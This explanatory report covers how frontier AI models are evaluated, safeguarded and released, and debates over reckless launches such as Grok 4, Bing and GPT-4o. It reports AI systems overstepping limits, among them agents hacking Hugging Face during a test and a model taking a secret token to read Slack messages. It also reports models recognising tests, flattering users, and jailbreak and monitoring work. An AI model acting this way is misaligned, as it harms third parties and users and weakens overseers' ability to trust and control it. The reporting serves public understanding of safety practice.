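# Reckless and prudent release of AI products: the experts' criticisms and the proposed alternatives

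## What happens between training an AI model and releasing it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. The company first has the model predict text from an enormous dataset, then rewards it for solving problems and for behaving as the company wants, which is called reinforcement learning. Engineers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Nobody specifies in advance everything the finished model will be able to do, so the company has to test it to find out.

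Release means making a model available to people outside the company that built it, as OpenAI did with Astra on September 3, 2026. Deployment means putting a model to real use anywhere, so a law firm that drafts contracts with Astra has deployed it. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own unreleased model for real work, as when OpenAI's engineers wrote code with Astra. The difference between release and deployment matters because a model can do harm before any customer has seen it, though news coverage tends to treat the two words as synonyms.

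Astra is a useful example because OpenAI published several accounts of how it prepared the model for release. But those accounts come from the company itself, and the process was probably more careful than usual because Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in its highest risk category for hacking ability.

### Finding out what the model can do

Companies set their rules for this stage in a safety framework, a written policy on which risks they test for and what they will do at given levels of risk. Examples include Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing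 it. A model at the "Critical" level opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's own staff run most of the capability tests. On August 7, after a few days of results, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

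OpenAI needed several more rounds of testing to settle the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, but the score overstated its skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and broke in with that. Staff therefore built a second test from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Finally, experts set Astra to work on a real browser, supervising for safety but giving no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official version.

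The product of all this is a classification. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

A company with a fixed launch date can save time here by relying on automated tests and doing fewer slow ones, such as expert trials or laboratory studies. OpenAI anticipated this in its 2025 framework, writing that more frequent launches call for tests that scale, with deeper checks from time to time. Assuming the worst about a model is a respectable way to skip the slow tests, but it is safe only if the company accepts the stricter rules that come with the higher rating. In biology, Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning thresholds on three of four question-based tests, and OpenAI treated it as High without waiting for further laboratory studies that might have changed the verdict.

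### Finding out how it behaves

Behaviour tests check whether a model that can, for example, break into a browser tends to do so without being asked. In one test, OpenAI's researchers took extremely hard hacking exercises and added a second, easier target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, while Astra never did.

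The researchers also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from inside OpenAI, had each model produce the next step, and used an automated monitor to grade the results. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, though nothing in the conversation showed that anyone had allowed this.

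These low rates are encouraging, but models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A deadline at this stage mostly cuts the time for following up on test results. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran a different simulation in which Astra did attack outside targets. The institute was still investigating how far Astra's suspicion that the setting was fake explained the attacks when OpenAI published the results.

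Meanwhile the company is already using the model internally, and this can go wrong. Earlier that summer, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not among the models involved, but one of them was unreleased. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models in training and testing, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Before staff could use Astra for coding, it had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers and users intend.

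### Building safeguards and attacking them

Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, and Astra has several layers of them. Engineers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate programs monitor its internal activity and its answers, and can block a reply. OpenAI can restrict or ban the accounts of users who keep probing the safeguards, and it reserves some abilities for users it has vetted.

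Red-teamers then try to get past the model's safeguards, usually with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI automated much of this work, and the part it measured used about 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and engineers added countermeasures. Four private red-teaming firms also attacked the model and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

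Each fix needs another round of attack, and a fixed release date leaves less time for those rounds. A company can make up some of the time by launching with cruder safeguards than it would like. OpenAI did this with Astra. Two days before launch, it warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the protections would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. This inconveniences users, but it seems much better than launching with safeguards that are too loose.

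Outside organisations also test the model, usually an early checkpoint and under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes independent tests, reviews of the company's own methods, and trials in which specialists judge how useful the model would be for a harmful project. The company controls the outsiders' access, so it can easily cut their testing time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra.

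### The decision and the launch

At OpenAI, the findings go into two internal reports, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to launch. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Google, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, an internal body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the model is safe enough) before broad deployment.

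The evidence such a group considers is usually mixed. Astra behaved better than Sol on most of OpenAI's tests, but it was harder to monitor. Monitors rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra wrote less of it and could control its content far better. OpenAI called the decrease substantial but launched the model anyway, arguing that it was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. Reasonable people could have weighed these findings differently, and test scores can't determine who would be right.

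The framework also leaves room for judgment. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August the company paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its new controls, let other work continue, and announced that it would revise the framework.

When a developer launches a model, it also publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. This is the easiest step to postpone, since the product works without it. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. A spokesperson called the card "forthcoming" on April 2, but it had still not appeared a week later. The contents of system cards also vary. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) listed more than ten biological and chemical evaluations by Anthropic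 for Claude 4 Opus, and none for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

The company then releases the model, often in stages. OpenAI's Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and over the following days to paying users and to developers building their own products on it. The public version refuses to write working demonstrations of security flaws, but OpenAI planned a version with looser safeguards for vetted defenders. In testing, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks requiring such demonstrations under the standard safeguards and 92% under the looser ones. Anthropic similarly released one new model in two versions: Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners. When a company is rushing to meet a release date, it shortens the pauses between stages and has less chance to learn from one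 group of users before admitting the next.

Work on the model continues after launch. OpenAI uses an automated monitor to check Astra's reasoning and actions. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, though OpenAI concedes that harm can happen before it does. On September 22, OpenAI also updated Astra's card to correct the scores on a health test that the company had set up wrongly. Incidents also affect how companies judge later models. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

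### Hosted models and open weights

OpenAI could take the steps it took after September 3 only because Astra runs on computers that OpenAI or its cloud partners control. Customers send requests and get answers back, but never hold a copy of the model. A company that hosts its model this way can tighten a filter overnight, ban an account, swap in a corrected version or switch the model off. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model that had played a key role in it. Switching a model off stops it from breaking into more systems, though it doesn't undo the break-ins that have already happened.

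When a developer releases a model with open weights, as OpenAI did in 2025 with gpt-oss, it publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and train them further. The developer can publish a better version later, but it cannot recall the copies. Filters on the developer's servers don't work on these copies, because users' requests no longer pass through those servers. A user with some skill can also train the model to stop refusing requests.

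So a developer has to test an open-weight model for what others could turn it into. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it, to see whether an attacker could push it to the High level in areas such as biology or hacking. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the method, and OpenAI changed it in response to their comments. The company also delayed the launch, and Analytics Insight linked its caution to the fact that an open-weight release can't be undone.

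### Why general-purpose models are hard to test

Astra is harder to test than payroll software, whose maker knows what customers will do with it. Astra's users ask about symptoms, fill in web forms, write legal drafts and look for software bugs, and they can combine steps that look harmless individually into something harmful. Testers have to guess which uses matter most and build tests for those. Google does this by outlining scenarios in which a model might help someone cause mass harm. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google called the resulting estimates "highly uncertain" because historical data was lacking.

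The model also keeps changing while it is being tested. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, and other outside testers worked with pre-release checkpoints, some of them with the refusals removed. Each result applies to one checkpoint in one configuration, and how well it carries over to the version customers get is a matter of judgment. Even after launch, a model can exist in several versions under one name. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its chat product differs slightly from the one it offers developers.

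Testing an AI agent can itself hurt someone, which was rarely a problem with older software. The Hugging Face breach began as an evaluation. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model it was still developing had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test. The obvious remedy is to seal the test off from the internet, but that makes the test less like real use, and the model may detect the difference.

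### What people disagree about

Some uncertainty will therefore remain at launch, and people disagree about how much of it a company may pass on to the public and who should decide. Companies with similar evidence have made different choices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, while Anthropic held that its own most capable models needed no pause so long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Those who favour earlier release argue that real use exposes faults no laboratory would find and that delay withholds benefits, including from the people who defend computer systems. Those who favour waiting answer that the public has not agreed to be part of the test and that some harms cannot be undone. Some would leave the decision to the developer, which knows the model best, while others want regulators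 or independent testers to have a say that the developer cannot overrule. The decision on Astra was OpenAI's, and an official told Axios that the company had informed the White House of the delay voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

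## What do experts mean when they call a release reckless?

Critics who call a release reckless usually mean that the company knew its product might do serious harm and launched it without a good enough reason. This is close to the legal meaning of the word. The law separates recklessness from accident and negligence, though all three can look much the same once the damage has happened.

### Accident, negligence and recklessness

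Suppose a driver hits a cyclist. If a newly serviced tyre burst without warning, the collision was an accident. If the driver missed a red light while reading a message, they were negligent, because a careful person would have seen it. If the driver knew their brakes were failing and set off anyway to avoid being late, they were reckless.

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for criminal law that many US states have drawn on, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The disregard must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A negligent person, by contrast, should have been aware of the risk but wasn't.

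Because testing reveals dangers, an AI company that tests thoroughly and launches anyway can look more reckless than one that barely tested. But avoiding tests is a poor defence if the company already suspects what they would find, because suspecting a danger is a way of being aware of it.

Jacob Coxon's criticism of his two former employers follows the legal distinction between negligence and recklessness quite closely, though he didn't use legal terms. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is roughly a charge of negligence. He charged Anthropic's staff with recklessness,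 saying that they understand the risks well and are racing to get there first regardless.

Experts seldom dispute that AI companies know about the catastrophic risks of their products, so most of the argument is about whether taking those risks is justified. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped create modern AI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

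### Weighing a delay against a harm

To judge whether a risk is justified, one has to compare it with the cost of avoiding it. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of this comparison in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Under his formula, people are negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

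B < P × L

Precautions rarely remove a risk entirely, so the P that matters is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose a company can launch a model now or spend another month testing it, at a cost of $200 million. The harm it worries about, perhaps a cyberattack that shuts down banks and hospitals, would cost $50 billion. If the extra month lowers the chance of the attack from 1.0% to 0.4%, it saves an expected $300 million, and the company owes it to the public to wait. If the month lowers the chance only to 0.8%, it saves an expected $100 million, and the company may launch. The break-even point is a drop of 0.4 percentage points, or one attack avoided for every 250 such launches delayed.

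Nobody can tell these two situations apart. Measuring the difference directly would require about a thousand comparable launches with the extra month and a thousand without it, to see whether disasters fell from ten to four or from ten to eight. Test scores aren't enough either, because turning Astra's hacking scores into the probability of a $50 billion attack requires guessing who will try, how often the safeguards will stop them and how quickly the defenders will respond.

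The size of the loss matters just as much. If the attack would cost $500 billion, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.04 percentage points, but if the attack would cost $5 billion, the delay has to lower the risk by 4 points. The burden is harder to estimate than the company's sales forecasts suggest, because the public also loses whatever customers would have done with the model that month.

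The company doesn't bear the whole loss, either. Suppose lawsuits and lost business would cost it $5 billion of the $50 billion. Then the month that saves everyone a total of $300 million saves the company only $30 million, and a company that considers only its own finances will launch.

In the same example, a company that assumed 0.2 points when a competent team would have found 0.6 is negligent. If the company's own staff had estimated 6 points, so that a $200 million delay would have prevented $3 billion of expected harm, and the managers launched anyway, it would be fair to call the release reckless. This would be true even if no attack ever happened, because the word applies to the decision.

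Hand's formula works acceptably for harms that society can price and survive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this kind of comparison in October 2026, when he told Politico that the world "should accept some harm from AI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*). He argued that AI's benefits far outweigh harms such as misuse, scams and hacks (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*).

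The formula is much less helpful with extinction, because almost any value placed on human survival justifies almost any delay that lowers the risk at all. Hubinger's 10% estimate covers the technology as a whole over ten years, and nobody knows how much of that risk, if any, one company could remove by holding back one model for a month.

### What the critics allege

Experts who call a release reckless may be making any of four charges: that the company documented no testing, that it tested for too short a time, that it overrode warnings it had, or that no existing method can show such a system to be safe. These charges call for different remedies. A company can answer the first by publishing the missing documents, but that won't help much if nobody knows how to run an adequate test.

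The complaint about missing documents is the easiest to check. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic made this complaint in July 2025 about Grok 4, a model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model.

The criticism that testing is too short is often a prediction about how racing will affect a company. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition already pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He adds that if Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the Hugging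 Face breach, this is partly luck.

The companies reply that safety comes first. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Both companies also paused some evaluations in the summer of 2026, after their models broke out of test environments.

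The companies gave something up when they paused, so the pauses are better evidence than the promises. Still, neither shows an outsider whether a given model was tested enough. Apollo Research's three days with Astra sound short, but whether they were too short depends on what Apollo would have found with more time.

The best-known recent accusation that a company has overridden warnings is that Anthropic has overridden its own. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers object that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and call on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the Turing Award winner Judea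 Pearl. By November 24 there were more than 1,000 signers, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The Center supported the statement with three more specific complaints, which *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises. The Center says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. It says that in February Anthropic weakened its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, by dropping its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. It also accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

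In its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center applies "reckless" to the attempt to build self-improving AI and consolidate power, rather than to a particular release. A reader could fully agree with the announcement and still think that Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 properly before launching it. A warning about where the technology is heading also differs from a warning about one product, such as a tester's report that a model will help with an attack despite its safeguards. If managers override such a report, it is fairly easy to say what they should have done instead.

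Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of the diagnosis. Days after Coxon left, he called the speed of AI's progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down", CBS News reported. But he told CNN that developing AI too slowly would also make things much more likely to go wrong, because the wrong people would end up controlling the technology. That remark appears in 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese report on Coxon's dispute with the company.

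In terms of Hand's formula, Amodei is saying that a delay by a careful company may raise P. If he is right, the risk of going ahead is justified, perhaps even obligatory. Coxon disagrees. According to the same report, he objects to the consequentialist philosophy Anthropic's leaders use to explain why they must work at the frontier, and says they have given up too early on negotiating with other parties. Bengio also rejects the argument. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he observes that each American company believes it must arrive before the others because only it will use the technology morally, which can't be true of them all.

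Bengio's main criticism is that adequate methods for building AI safely don't exist. He writes that no company or country is prepared to do it, and that safety work at the companies sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. Several people inside the companies agree that the methods are inadequate. Nolan reports that Hubinger said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and isn't clearly on track to get one. Marks, speaking for himself, said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Coxon told Axios that models now detect when they are being tested and reason about it, which may partly explain a good result.

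Executives at both companies answer that more capable models tend to follow their users' intentions better, though they concede that the consequences can be worse when such a model goes wrong. They also hope that stronger models will help work out how to make their successors safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made this argument in September 2026, but he also called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured binding rules that might slow every company down.

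The argument from good behaviour fits some of the evidence on Astra, which avoided forbidden targets in OpenAI's test where its predecessor had often attacked them. But the argument relies on average behaviour, and Bengio is worried about rare cases. The hope that future models will solve the problem can't justify much today, because the safety of those models is itself in question.

The charge has its own weakness, because it applies equally to every frontier release, whether the company tested for six months or for a weekend. Someone who fully accepts it should want the companies to stop building more powerful models, and should care little how well they test the current ones.

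### Grok 4

Grok 4 is a better case for working out what "reckless" means because the critics were talking about one release. xAI launched the model in July 2025, about a day after an earlier version of its chatbot praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company published no system card.

Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* that Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Barak said that the chatbot offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training, and that a "companion mode" amplified the emotional dependence that chatbots already cause. Marks, who used the word "reckless", conceded that Google and OpenAI also had problems with their safety evaluations,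 but said that they at least did something to assess safety before launch and wrote down what they found.

xAI had promised to do this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it joined other companies in committing to disclose what its models could do and how it had assessed their risks, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports. It had also published a draft risk policy, with a promise to update it within three months, and had missed that deadline. Musk could hardly plead ignorance of the general danger, since he had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014.

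Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was advising xAI at the time, replied that the company had done some evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI described two faults that it had fixed after the launch. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found the MechaHitler meme and repeated it. When they asked what it thought about something, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Testers could hardly have caught the first fault much earlier, because the meme was only about a day old at launch, but they could have found the second by asking the model a few political questions.

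In August 2025, about six weeks after the launch, xAI published its first model card (another name for a system card) and a finished risk framework. In the card, xAI acknowledged that Grok 4 had strong abilities in biology and chemistry, and that preventing misuse therefore depended on safeguards. It also reported that, with safeguards in place, the model answered hardly any harmful requests on most of the company's tests, even when the tester used a jailbreak.

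The most detailed criticism of these documents is AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Its author had found no meaningful safeguards in Grok 4 at launch. After xAI published the model card, the model still complied with a plain request for instructions on making sarin, a nerve agent, though it began refusing soon afterwards. xAI mentioned no red-teaming of its safeguards.

The framework allowed release only if Grok lied less than half the time on a test called MASK, which checks whether a model will say something false when its instructions push it to. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. This threshold was meant to address the risk that the model itself might act against its developers' wishes. AI Lab Watch points out that a model can lie in 49% of cases and still pass,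 and that even a good score would reveal little about whether a model secretly pursues its own goals.

The card's first version also cited a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Grok 4 without safeguards could plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much as other frontier models could. xAI removed the passage within about two days without announcing the change, and it's not clear why.

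All this makes Hendrycks's defence weaker than it first appears. If xAI already had its biology and chemistry results in July, it knew Grok 4 needed safeguards and launched it before it had ones that worked. That is closer to recklessness than launching without knowing, which is what xAI did if the results came later. The best argument in the company's favour is that Grok 4 may not have added much risk, because other models on the market, some of them with open weights, could give similar help. AI Lab Watch itself considers the misuse of hosted models a relatively small problem, partly for this reason.

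xAI therefore does publish more than it did in July 2025, but its reputation has not recovered. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it fell from fourth place to seventh and got a failing grade, along with DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. The grade is for safety practice as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about how xAI now prepares a release.

### Rival critics and missing documents

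Barak and Marks worked for xAI's competitors, which is an obvious objection to their criticism. Barak raised it himself, writing that he hadn't wanted to post about Grok for that reason, "but it's not about competition". Readers don't have to take his word for it, because anyone could check whether xAI had published a system card. Marks has also criticised AI developers as a group, which includes his own employer. In 2026 he said that they keep building a technology they think could cause extinction, partly because of commercial pressure.

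Rivalry may still affect which faults people publicise. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to see system cards as the mark of a responsible company, since their employers already publish them, and are perhaps less eager to propose a standard their employers would fail.

Some of Anthropic's critics may also have interests of their own. The signers of the November statement include Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Hendrycks, who had defended xAI over Grok 4, led the organisation behind the statement. The statement appeared the day before Anthropic sold its shares to the public. Bengio runs a nonprofit, LawZero, that is trying to recruit the researchers he urges to leave. But Pinker and Pearl have no obvious commercial stake, and readers can check the company's policy to test the claim that it dropped its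 commitments to pause.

Some sceptics suspect that insiders talk of extinction to make the products sound powerful, raise the companies' valuations and invite regulation that would favour the incumbents. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report this view but find it hard to reconcile with months of conversations in which people at the companies sounded increasingly frightened. It fits Coxon especially poorly, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested and so gains nothing if its valuation rises. He does still hold equity in OpenAI.

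The other objection is correct that missing documents don't prove missing tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, and Marks accepted that Google had nonetheless tested its models. Barak said only that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Marks went further, saying that xAI did nothing to assess and document safety before launch. He was right that the documents were missing, but he couldn't have known whether xAI had run tests.

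However, secret tests are of little use to anyone outside the company. Marks asked which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results showed a need for more safeguards, and outsiders can't answer those questions from a bare assurance that tests took place. xAI had also promised to disclose its risk assessments, and it broke that promise at launch regardless of any tests it had run in private. On the evidence available in July 2025, it was fair to call the release "irresponsible", but whether it was "reckless" in the strict sense depended on what xAI knew at the time, which outsiders couldn't tell from anything the company had published.

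## Which releases have been criticised as rushed, and what went wrong?

Leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own post-mortems reveal more about what companies knew at launch in several other criticised releases, which makes it possible to examine whether rushing caused harm. It did so only if the company cut some work short, that work would probably have caught the fault, and the fault hurt someone. Critics usually have good evidence for only one or two of these conditions.

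### Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023, a day after Google announced a rival called Bard. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release until March 14. Microsoft said it had red-teamed the system with OpenAI. It had also tested earlier versions in India, where a user complained on a company forum in November 2022 that the bot was misbehaving. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the new version out without more training.

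Within days of the release of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, users were publishing conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and admitted that it hadn't fully envisaged people using the chatbot for entertainment. On February 17 Microsoft capped sessions at five questions, which mostly solved the problem.

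Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in the lab. This is hard to accept, since testers can also have two-hour conversations with a chatbot, but a few dozen testers will try fewer odd things than a million users.

The harm was mostly embarrassment, but there is fairly good evidence that Microsoft rushed the launch. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented it as the start of a race with Google, and OpenAI had reportedly warned about this kind of hurry. OpenAI worked on GPT-4 for another five weeks, and its own version caused no similar scandal. The comparison is rough, because Microsoft had connected the model to a search engine and given it different instructions, so the extra weeks may not explain the difference.

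### The launch of GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One person told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team confirmed that the schedule had been tight but said the week had been long enough to finish the tests. A spokesperson said OpenAI hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

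It's less clear what the company knew at the time. The Wall Street Journal reported that an analysis finished after the launch put GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. But in the system card published that August, OpenAI rated the model "Medium" for persuasion, which its rules allowed. OpenAI also delayed the riskiest new feature, a voice that could hold a natural conversation, to do more safety work. It opened the feature to a small group of users in late July.

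Direct evidence of compressed testing is rare, but critics and a member of the testing team agree that GPT-4o's tests were compressed into a week. Linking that short schedule to any harm is much harder. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. GPT-4o later became notorious for flattering its users and for its effect on vulnerable people, and another month of the same tests would probably have missed both problems.

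### The flattering update, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o. It made no announcement because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o had gone through the normal review. Automated tests of things like maths, coding and personality mostly looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling people what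 they want to hear, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

The only warning came from employees whose job is to spend time talking to each new model. Some of them reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh this vague unease against good numbers, and it decided to launch, which it now says was the wrong call. Willison (2025), commenting on the post-mortem, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the human testers.

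By Sunday, April 27, users' reactions had made the problem obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault lasting a few days can reach many people. The company promised to test for sycophancy, to announce even subtle updates, and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment.

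The evidence that this update was rushed is weak, though people often cite it as a rushed release. OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline, and it ran all its usual tests. Running them for longer would have produced the same reassuring scores. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it didn't wait to find out what was bothering its testers, which might have taken a few days.

Some critics blame training. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces the flattery to OpenAI's use of ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI partly agrees, saying that this signal probably helped weaken the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the fault was in the model before release, and a delay would have helped only if someone had used the time to look for it.

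### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Raine and Raine's *Complaint* (2025) includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

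No court has ruled on the family's allegations. They allege that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google and compressed months of safety testing into a week. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the family, says that ChatGPT validated and encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. According to Fortune, the family also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement above safety. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

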